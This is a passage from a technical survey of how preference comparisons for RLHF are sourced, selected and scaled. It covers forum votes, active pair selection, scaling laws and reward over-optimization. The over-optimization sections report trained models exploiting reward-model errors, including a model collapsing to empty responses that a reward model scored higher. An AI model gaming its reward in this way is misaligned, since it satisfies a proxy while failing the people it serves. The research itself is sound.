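| Adversarial | 83.0 → 86.4 | 84.0 → 83.5 | 85.9 → 85.5 |
| Safety | 89.2 → 90.0 | 90.0 → 89.6 | 87.0 → 86.6 |

As in the 2021 experiments, the gains were largest with the fewest pairs. A likely reason is that much of what a reward model has to learn, such as noticing that an answer is wrong or off the point, is the same across tasks. A model that has learned this from votes can use its few expensive labels to learn what is specific to the task. The votes can therefore replace some of the labeled pairs. On the objective tests, 7,000 pairs plus the votes did better than 100,000 pairs alone (74.9 against 72.2), but not as well as 800,000 pairs alone (78.1). These results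 give only a rough idea of how many pairs the votes can replace, because the three datasets differ in much more than size.

More preference data helps less when a team already has a lot, which weakens the simplest argument for collecting it. Adding 15 million votes to 800,000 existing pairs raises scores on the objective tests by less than a point and slightly lowers them on the adversarial and safety tests. The votes help a great deal when a team is starting in a new field with a few thousand labels.

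Alibaba also tried the method in its own RLHF pipeline, training a 32-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward model. Using the reward model that was first trained on votes raised scores on five in-house tests by 1.1 points (open questions) to 7.9 points (code), but raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.1.

### The choice of forum

To decide where to collect 15 million pairs, Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested it on five benchmarks. The version trained on StackExchange scored highest on all five. On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, it scored 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora.

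Averaged over the five benchmarks, the model scored about 9 points higher when trained on StackExchange than on either of the other two datasets. When the researchers later trained the same model on 2 million StackExchange pairs, 2.5 times as many, the average rose by only 0.7 points. Changing the source therefore helped far more than adding data, at least for a model of this size. The range of topics mattered surprisingly little, since pairs from the mathematics board alone did almost as well as pairs from the whole site.

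StackExchange has strict moderation, and its voters often know the subject. Alibaba got the votes for free, but the site's moderators and voters had already done much of a careful curator's work.

Filtering supports the same reading. Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to remove the Quora pairs in which it preferred the rejected reply, which raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4. The same filter added only half a point for StackExchange. They nevertheless argue against treating disagreement in forum data as noise. When they trained a model only on pairs that the filter would have removed, it scored far below chance, at 15.8 on RewardBench in the most extreme group. Reversing that model's choices would give a score of 84.2, about as good as a model trained on the pairs the filter kept. They take this to mean that the discarded votes express real but opposite preferences.

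The experiment doesn't show whether the labels reflect honest differences of taste or random mistakes. A filter that selects every label that conflicts with its own ranking will collect reversed labels even if voters made their mistakes at random, and a model trained on reversed labels learns to choose the worse reply.

Votes have another weakness. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that popular posts appear more often on the web, so a model may have seen them in pretraining and predict their popularity from familiarity rather than from the text. This could waste part of the training data, though familiarity can't easily explain gains on test sets whose responses came from language models.

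### Signals cheaper than votes

Researchers have since looked for other sources of labels. *GRAM-R²* (2025) uses a model's own predictions to label new data. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on feedback that users give in real conversations. Its models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, matched or beat conventional reward models, including some much larger ones, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test further scaling.

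Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained a reward model without collecting any preferences. They split short passages of web text about mathematics in two and trained the model to prefer each passage's true continuation to continuations from other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons. After 11 million tokens of training, average accuracy on the newer version of RewardBench had risen by up to 7.7 points.

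They then used one of these reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama, whose accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. Two reward models that Liu and colleagues had trained on 26 million curated pairs gave 41.9% and 43.9%. But their own reward model gave 39.9% before any training on web text, so that training accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points gained.

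More comparisons helped Fan and colleagues. Raising the batch size from 8 to 32, which gives over four times as many comparisons from the same amount of text, increased the gain on the benchmark from 1.0 to 7.7 points. But with the amount of text held fixed, a better-filtered source gave a gain of 7.7 points and a weaker one 5.3. Where they cut the passages mattered even more. Cutting at sentence boundaries gave a gain of only 0.8 points, compared with 7.7 when cuts could fall anywhere. They think this is because the freer cuts left more neighbouring passages from the same document in each batch, which made the wrong continuations harder to tell from the right one.

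## The case for choosing which comparisons to collect

Researchers who favour active selection think the value of a preference pair depends on the model being trained, whereas people who curate or enlarge datasets tend to treat it as fixed. If a model can already predict which response people will choose, it will learn almost nothing from a label on that pair, however accurate. The same pair might be very useful early in training and worthless a week later. On this view, a developer should decide which comparisons to pay for as training goes on, using the model's own estimates to find the pairs it would learn most from.

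Even odds alone don't identify those pairs. A reward model might give each of two answers a 50% chance of winning because they are nearly identical, in which case people would split evenly and a label would be random. Or the answers might be very different but address a kind of question missing from the model's training data, in which case a label would improve the model a lot. To separate these cases, researchers train an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random values, and check whether its members agree. If they all predict 50%, a label would add little information. If half give the first answer a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label would be strong evidence against half of the models.

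In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used uncertainty estimates of this kind to choose queries for a reward model, and reached high performance with far fewer queries. The result depended heavily on the rule for choosing pairs from the estimates. They kept the language model fixed.

### Updating the model while labels arrive

In ordinary offline training, a developer collects all the labels on responses from the SFT model before training, so the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike those it learned from. In online training, the model being trained writes the responses (on-policy data), so annotators always judge the kind of answer it currently gives. Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches, an approach somewhere between the two.

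Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after SFT and used 200,000 different prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the annotator. It drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so it sometimes chose the response it had scored lower. They used the same simulator to estimate win rates against the SFT model on 1,000 new prompts.

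| Method | Who writes the responses | Pair that goes to the annotator | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | SFT model | random | once, after all the labels |
| Periodic RLHF | latest trained model | random | every 25,600 choices, by training again from the start |
| Online RLHF | current model | random pair out of 16 responses | after every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | current model | most informative pair out of 16 responses | after every 64 choices |

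After each batch of 64 choices, the online methods adjust the reward model slightly and then the language model. The reward model gives a probability $p$ that one response beats a second. Training makes the first response more likely if $p$ is above 0.5 and less likely if it is below. Each pair enters the calculation in both orders, so when $p$ is 0.7, the better response gets a signal of +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2.

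Models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A nudge of 0.02, for instance, would turn +0.2 and −0.2 into +0.22 and −0.18, so training encourages good responses slightly more than it discourages bad ones. The nudge worked better than lowering the learning rate or going back to a version from before the collapse, though they don't explain why it works.

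### Choosing two responses out of sixteen

Sixteen responses can form 120 pairs. To choose among them, the information-directed method adds 100 small output heads to the reward model. Each head sums the outputs of two networks, one that training adjusts and one that keeps its random starting values. The random parts make the heads' predictions differ at first. As labels accumulate, the predictions converge on pairs like those the annotator has judged but still differ on unfamiliar ones. The heads add less than 5% to the reward model's size.

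Every head predicts how likely one response is to beat the other, and the method picks the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most:

$$(Y_*, Y'_*) = \arg\max_{Y,\,Y'} \mathrm{Var}_Z\big[p(Y \succeq Y' \mid X, Z)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two of the sixteen responses, and $Z$ is the index of the head. The variance is 0 if every head predicts 50%, and 0.16 if half predict 90% and half predict 10%.

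One example prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance, which Asghari et al. call infomin, is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Choosing between them reveals at most a preference in wording. The pair with the highest variance, infomax, is "positive" and "Neutral.", and choosing between them shows which answer is right. Another prompt asks for the main reason behind a 1933 order against hoarding gold. The infomin responses are almost identical, while the infomax responses give different arguments for the same conclusion.

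These examples come from the reward model before it had learned from any labels, when its heads could only reflect how differently the underlying model represents the two texts. The examples therefore show the method avoiding near-duplicates, which a much simpler rule could also do. The more interesting benefit should come later, when the heads have learned enough to skip pairs that look different but whose winner is no longer in doubt.

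This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier active methods achieved two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts.

It is harder to say how much of this tenfold gain comes from selection. In their plot, periodic and online RLHF both do much better than offline RLHF, and the information-directed method does better still, but they quantify the gain only for the full method. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also interprets the plot as showing that the simpler methods help but do not match the information-directed method.

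The online and offline methods also differ in how they train the language model, not just in when they collect labels. For every 64 choices, the online methods train the language model on 512 ordered response pairs, half of them from an extra batch of prompts. Most of these pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. The offline method trains on 128 ordered pairs sampled at random. Some of the online advantage may therefore come from getting more training out of the same reward model. The comparison between the two online methods has fewer confounds. They differ only in how they choose pairs and in the design of the reward model's heads, and the new design didn't help the other methods.

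### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF. To get this figure, they fitted the following curve to the win rates of each method:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the methods. The share of comparisons that the trained model loses, $1 - w$, falls as a power law, and each doubling of $n$ multiplies it by $2^{-b}$. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline choices that would match $n$ choices with the new method:

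$$n_{\mathrm{off}} = a_{\mathrm{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\mathrm{new}}}\right)^{b_{\mathrm{new}}/b_{\mathrm{off}}}$$

If $b$ is larger for the new method, its advantage keeps growing. The gain rises from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million only if $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF.

The thousandfold gain is a guess, unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured, though with a simulated annotator. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each. Projecting to a million choices extends the new method's curve fivefold, but projecting to a billion extends the offline curve 5,000-fold, and small errors grow over that distance. If the offline $b$ were 10% higher, and 20,000 choices still matched 200,000, the projected gain would be about 460 instead of 1,000. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison.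 If offline RLHF levelled off early, it might never match the new method, however many labels it had. If the new method levelled off first, its advantage would shrink.

There is some theory about how much the choice of pairs can achieve. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, studied a simpler case, in which a developer generates many responses in advance, chooses all the pairs before seeing any labels, and then trains with DPO. Under some simplifying assumptions, and with enough labels, they prove a limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one on the RLHF objective $J$:

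$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi_n) \le \frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

They also prove a lower limit of the same form. Here $n$ is the number of labels and $C$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction in which the model's parameters could move, and $I$ measures how much each direction affects the model's behaviour. Roughly, the trace ($\mathrm{tr}$) adds up importance divided by information over all directions. Suppose two directions matter equally. Pairs that split their information evenly give a trace of 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. A 90 to 10 split gives 11.1, so the same guarantee requires about 2.8 times as many labels. If all the responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, some directions get no information, and adding labels will not help.

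This makes selection and quantity directly comparable, because halving the trace has the same effect as doubling the number of labels. It also means that the benefit of selection is a factor that stays constant as $n$ grows. The proof covers a single round of collection from a fixed pool of responses, so it doesn't contradict DeepMind's projection. But it suggests that an advantage that keeps growing would have to come mainly from the repeated updating.

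Han and colleagues' practical rule uses the starting model to choose the best pairs, and their guarantee holds only if training doesn't change the model much. In simulations, the rule did much better than comparing the responses that the starting model was most likely to write, which is roughly what many developers do. They also used it to pick 50% or 60% of about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. Judged by GPT-4.1, this model had a higher win rate than one trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. Selection can therefore help even without online training, though they didn't test the rule on large models.

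### Selecting pairs for a shared dataset

DeepMind's method collects labels to suit one model while it trains. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used selection to build reusable datasets. Thirty open models answered each prompt from UltraFeedback, and an ensemble much like DeepMind's estimated how good each response was and how uncertain that estimate was. A selection rule used these estimates to pick two responses, an LLM judge scored them, and the ensemble learned from the result before the next batch.

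Melikidze and colleagues used each completed dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and, separately, an ordinary reward model. The table shows the gain in points over the starting model, which averaged 50.6 on four benchmarks and scored 29.0 on the reward-model test. They treat differences of less than 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models as noise.

| Rule | How it picks two responses | DPO model | Reward model |
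|---|---|---|---|
| Random | at random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | most uncertainty about which would win | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two that each have a good chance of being the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | a safe favourite and its strongest rival | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | one that may be the best and one that may be the worst | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | the widest gap that the estimates allow | +12.0 | +33.9 |
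| MaxMin | the best and the worst, after the judge has scored all 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | a large Qwen model's response over a small one's, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Three established selection rules did worse than random choice for DPO. Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in DeepMind's 2024 study, did worse on both measures. Melikidze et al. found that it and MaxMinLCB were good at finding strong responses, and so often compared two strong responses of similar quality. The team's own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select pairs with a wide gap in quality. They are based on the delta learning hypothesis, the idea that the gap between two responses matters more than how good either one is.

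Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better DPO model than training on 60,000 pairs chosen at random. More than four-fifths of DRTS's final advantage over random choice came from two of the four benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, which is judged by an LLM, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The advantage was only 3.1 points on school maths and 2.2 points on following precise instructions.

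Reward models needed far more data, about 40,000 selected pairs, to match the full dataset, and random pairs did fairly well. Melikidze and colleagues take this to mean that variety matters more for reward models than a wide gap does. DeltaQwen fits this reading. It always compares the same two models, and it produced the best DPO model in the table but by far the worst reward model.

The advantage also depends on the training method. Melikidze et al. repeated the test with SimPO and IPO, another relative of DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB still needed the fewest pairs to reach their best results, but random pairs did much better than they had with DPO when there were enough of them. A developer who uses one of these methods and already has a large dataset may therefore gain less from selection.

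Choosing which comparisons to collect saves labels but requires more computing. Ten thousand prompts require 300,000 responses, of which the judge needs to score only 20,000. The original UltraFeedback rule scores four responses per prompt, or about 240,000 for 60,000 prompts. Melikidze and colleagues, however, generated and scored all the responses in advance so that they could compare many rules. Using more computing to save labels makes sense when people do the labelling, but much less sense when a cheap model does.

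### When random pairs do as well

The strongest evidence against active selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which tests it directly in online training. The researchers trained four models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using an online version of DPO. Their selection rule first kept the prompts on which the model was least sure what to write, measured by how improbable its own responses were on average. From these prompts, it then took the response pairs with the largest implicit margin under the model being trained. They compared this rule with choosing pairs at random from the responses the model had just written.

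They ran the test on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts from Anthropic-HH and on UltraFeedback prompts. The labels came from three open reward models, one of them deliberately weak, and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, selection had the higher average win rate in 10 and random choice in 17. Random choice had the higher rate in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. With the full GPT-5 as judge, for example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on random pairs beat its SFT version 54.7% of the time. The same model trained on selected pairs won 49.0% of the time, which is no improvement over the SFT version.

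Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds when pairs were chosen at random. A developer with an automatic judge could use the extra time to collect many more random labels. The delay would matter less with human annotators, who might well take longer than three minutes to label a batch.

Selecting pairs made training more stable in some cases. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, it hardly changed. The three runs behind each average varied so much that some had probably collapsed while others were fine. Selection didn't always prevent large drops, though. Over the 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random pairs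 and in three with selected pairs.

The win rates did not reflect these collapses. In one Gemma-2B run, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, and all 16 sampled responses were empty after 500 steps. Yet the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70%, apparently because a reward model trained for safety gave empty responses higher scores. A Llama model that did well with the weak judge answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election. Asghari and colleagues measured only win rates, so their results don't show whether the models kept their general abilities.

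### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the conflict comes from the baseline. DeepMind's tenfold figure compares online training plus selection with offline RLHF, whereas both methods compared in *Random Is Hard to Beat* use online training. Online training could help a great deal while selection adds little. But in DeepMind's plot, selection also beats random pairs in online training, so the baseline can't fully explain the conflict.

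According to the paper that reported the negative result, modern models may be too strong for selection to matter, because even a random pair of their responses teaches enough. This doesn't fit well with DeepMind's result, where selection still helped a 9-billion-parameter model, which was larger than any in the paper. In the paper's own experiments, selection also didn't clearly improve the smaller models' win rates. The paper leaves open what would happen with 70 billion parameters or more, and its experiments covered only one selection rule.

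That rule may be a large part of the explanation. Like DRTS, it selects pairs with wide margins, but it measures them with the model's own probabilities instead of a reward model trained on labels. Deng and colleagues found that these two kinds of margin are only weakly correlated, so a large implicit margin doesn't guarantee a real difference in quality. It may just mean that the model has already learned the pair. At an implicit margin of 3, a label that agrees with the model has only about a tenth of the weight in the training update that a label on a pair with no margin has.

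The rule can't be the whole explanation either, because InfoMax is close to DeepMind's method yet did worse than random choice when Melikidze and colleagues trained with DPO. A more important difference may be whether the labels train the language model directly or through a reward model. In DeepMind's method, the labels train only the reward model. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores, mostly on pairs whose scores are far apart. The annotator can therefore judge the most uncertain pairs while the language model trains on clear ones. DPO has to use the same pairs for both purposes.

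The results so far fit this explanation. Training on InfoMax pairs produced a poor DPO model, but a reward model at least as good as one trained on random pairs. DeepMind also tried online training without a reward model, and the best version it found wasn't competitive. But none of these experiments isolated this factor, so the explanation hasn't been tested directly.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason why reward models might need different pairs. They argue that uncertainty about a margin matters only if it leaves the winner in doubt. Suppose a reward model puts one pair's margin between 1 and 5 and another's between −0.3 and 0.7. A rule that picks the widest range would choose the first pair, although every value in that range favours the same response. Zhao and Jun instead subtract the size of the estimated margin from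 half the width of the range. This gives 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so they would label the second, whose winner is still in doubt. DeepMind's rule already partly accounts for this because it compares probabilities, and the two ranges are about equally wide when converted to probabilities.

In theory, choosing which pairs to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a true margin of 1 and one with a margin of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a standard rule that spreads its labels evenly needs about 10,000 to get every winner right. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 200, because it stops labeling the easy pairs early and uses the rest of its labels on the hard one.

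Their rule favours near-ties, whereas Melikidze and colleagues had most success with wide gaps. But Zhao and Jun have a different goal. They want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and they leave open how much this would improve the language model. A practical weakness of the rule is that it will keep collecting labels for two different answers that people like equally, because the winner never becomes clear. Zhao and Jun's proofs avoid this by assuming no exact ties.

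### Answers the model rarely writes

Selection can only choose among responses that a model has already written. If a model gives a good answer to a hard question 1% of the time, 16 samples will include one only about 15% of the time. Melikidze and colleagues get around this by using 30 different models. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead encourage the model to write less familiar answers. They add a bonus to the training objective that grows with

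$$b(x,y,y') = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}$$

where $\psi$ is a numerical description of a response pair, $V$ summarizes the pairs that annotators have already compared, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is large for pairs unlike those in the record. Without it, Zhang and colleagues argue, a model may give up on a kind of answer after a few unlucky comparisons. It then rarely writes such answers again, so new labels don't correct the mistake. They report consistent gains over other exploration methods.

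This problem may be worst for questions with one correct answer. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) reports that all existing online methods, with or without active exploration, need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. Part of the difficulty is that when people almost always prefer one response, their choices reveal little about the size of its lead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a response with a 5-point lead 99.3% of the time and one with an 8-point lead more than 99.9% of the time, so it would take a great many labels to tell the two leads apart.

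Online selection is also hard to organize with real annotators. DeepMind's 20,000 choices amount to more than 300 rounds, with an update after each one. A simulator answers at once, but people would have to keep pace with the training run. Han and colleagues choose all their pairs in advance because, they point out, labelling is easier to manage in large batches. Periodic RLHF is a compromise that works better with shorter periods, but each period requires retraining the models. With DeepMind's period, the first retraining came only after 25,600 choices. By then, the information-directed method had already matched the performance that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

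## How fast the gains shrink as comparisons are added

All three approaches depend on how quickly extra comparisons lose their value. Collecting more makes sense if the tenth thousand comparisons improve a model nearly as much as the first thousand did, but if they add almost nothing, the money is better spent on checking or choosing pairs. Early experiments didn't produce a clean formula for this decline, partly because the value of the data also depends on how hard the developer trains the language model against the reward model.

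### Training too hard against a reward model

A reward model only estimates what people want, so a language model that keeps raising its reward score will eventually do so in ways people don't value. Researchers call this over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI study that introduced the gold-model setup, gives an example from best-of-N sampling. Out of 10 responses to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a sentence describing a tornado as a swirling cloud of air. The small model scored the tornado answer much higher than the sponge, while the gold model scored it below the average response.

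The OpenAI team used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

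The first formula is for best-of-N and the second is for reinforcement learning, each with its own constants. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors erode that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the gain is gone at 8 nats. The team chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

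The team gives two main reasons for the shortfall. The first is random error in the reward model's scores. If these errors vary as much as the true scores, and both follow a bell curve, only half of any apparent gain is real. Random error slows progress but never causes a loss, so the actual decline must have another cause. The team mostly attributes it to the second reason, which is responses unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

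Gold scores rose and over-optimization shrank as the number of comparisons grew. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ didn't follow a clean trend, though they had when the size of the reward model varied. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. New comparisons lowered the loss far more than repeated passes over the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.686. Four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

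The threshold of 2,000 comparisons probably does not apply generally. The team mentions that other internal results contradicted its finding that large models need as many comparisons as small ones to start improving. Deng and colleagues also later got clear improvements from DPO on 2,000 pairs.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality rises and then falls in the same way under training methods such as DPO, with quality measured by GPT-4 win rates instead of gold scores. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

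### More prompts are not more comparisons

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of scaling up each part of RLHF. They trained more than 20 models from the GLM family, with 9, 32 or about 200 billion parameters, on a mixture of chat, maths and code. In their best-known result, which used over 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, scores on maths and coding tests rose quickly at first and then hardly at all, even though the reward model's score kept rising.

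This finding is about prompts, which need no labels, so it doesn't show that extra comparisons stop helping. When Hou and colleagues added to the reward model's own training data, performance kept improving. In this test, which used maths questions, the variety of questions mattered more than the number of examples. With 55,000 examples in each set, five solutions to each of 11,000 questions gave a better reward model than 40 solutions to each of 1,375. The labels recorded whether each solution was correct, which is a cleaner signal than most preference data provides.

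The other ways of scaling up reinforcement learning soon brought little further improvement too. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, sampling 4 responses per prompt raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.5, but sampling 16 raised it to only 53.6. Stronger language models also gained less from the same reward model. On three reasoning benchmarks, the average gain fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for the largest. OpenAI had found the same pattern on a smaller scale, where a 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Over-optimization began at almost the same KL divergence for both.

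Adding prompts can even make results worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a method for selecting training prompts and found that results got noticeably worse when the share of newly collected data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper attributes this to a scarcity of good prompts.

### One limit from the data, another from the training

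In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula that accounts for both the number of comparisons and the amount of optimization. They model post-training as selection from a pool of responses whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer picks $M$ pairs in advance and learns which response in each pair is better. Later, each response is available with probability $p$, and the trained model must choose one of those available. The starting model chooses without regard to reward, and the trained model may move at most $K$ nats away from it.

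With $M$ pairs, the developer learns about no more than $2M$ responses. Any other response has only an average expected reward, so the model can do no better than choose the best response that appeared in the comparisons. The reward of that best response rises slowly as the number of responses grows. On average, it is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 responses, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. Each extra response is less likely to beat all the others, and when it does, it usually beats them by less.

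The divergence budget has a similar effect, because a model that concentrates on rare, excellent responses has to move away from its starting distribution. Picking the best of $N$ responses uses $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ nats of that budget, or about 3.6 for 100 responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

Aouad and colleagues derive both limits in the same way. For any positive number $t$, the gain $\Delta$ in expected true reward satisfies

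$$\Delta \le \frac{B}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $B$ can be either $K$ or $\ln(1 + 2pM)$. The first term falls as $t$ grows and the second rises, and the sum is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2B}/\sigma$. Putting that value back in gives

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

So the smaller of the two budgets determines how much the model can gain. They also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the limit by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this gives a complete ranking of about 775 responses. When data are the scarcer resource, the method achieves about 70% of the upper limit, regardless of how much data there is. Both the limit and the achievable gain therefore grow as the square root of the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$.

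The divergence limit does not require rewards to follow a bell curve exactly. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a limit of the same form for any rewards whose extreme values are no more common than in a bell curve. The limit could fail if very good responses were more common than that.

### What a tenfold increase buys

When data are the limit, the leading term in the formula is $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times as many, raises it from 2.53 to 3.55, which is about 40%. Later increases buy even less:

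| Comparisons | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | Rise from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 4.01 | 8% |

Doubling the leading term requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. A developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion.

These percentages describe the formula's leading term, not measured improvements. Aouad and colleagues fit the curve $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ to their results, and the intercept $a$ changes the ratios. With $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, for instance, the curve would have the same shape but sit lower, so the gain would rise from 1.53 to 2.55 over the same range, or by 67%.

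Data and optimization also have to grow together. In this model, a tenfold increase in data justifies at most about 2.3 more nats of optimization, which in best-of-N means about ten times as many responses per prompt. A developer with a small dataset who trains harder than that is mostly exploiting the reward model's errors. A developer who trains cautiously soon gains little from more data. Suppose $K$ is 4 nats and every response is available. That is enough to pick the best of 54 responses, and 1,431 comparisons are enough to rank all 54. Adding more comparisons can then raise the gain by at most about a quarter.

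This gives the small-data position some support when training is light. But the example has only one pool of responses, and a real dataset has to cover many kinds of request.

### Testing the curve

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, about a third of them on coding, and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They paired the responses to make 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total, and the 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The team then trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested the models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

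They used two kinds of optimization, best-of-N with N up to 8,192 and exponential tilting, which gives each response a weight that grows exponentially with its score, as the ideal solution to the RLHF objective does. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score at any optimization strength they tried. A developer without a gold model wouldn't know which strength was best, so the gains would be somewhat smaller in practice.

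The table shows how well four curves fit these peaks, measured by R², the share of the variation in the results that a curve accounts for.

| Reward model | Labels | Optimization | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | clean | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | clean | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
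| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | clean | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With clean labels, the square-root-logarithmic curve also reached 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model under both kinds of optimization, and 0.972 for the largest model with best-of-N.

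The results clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they don't settle whether the gain follows $\log M$ or $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, the two fit equally well, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fit very slightly better. For the two larger models with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better. The curves are hard to separate because $\ln M$ only doubles over the experiment, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is almost a straight line over that range.

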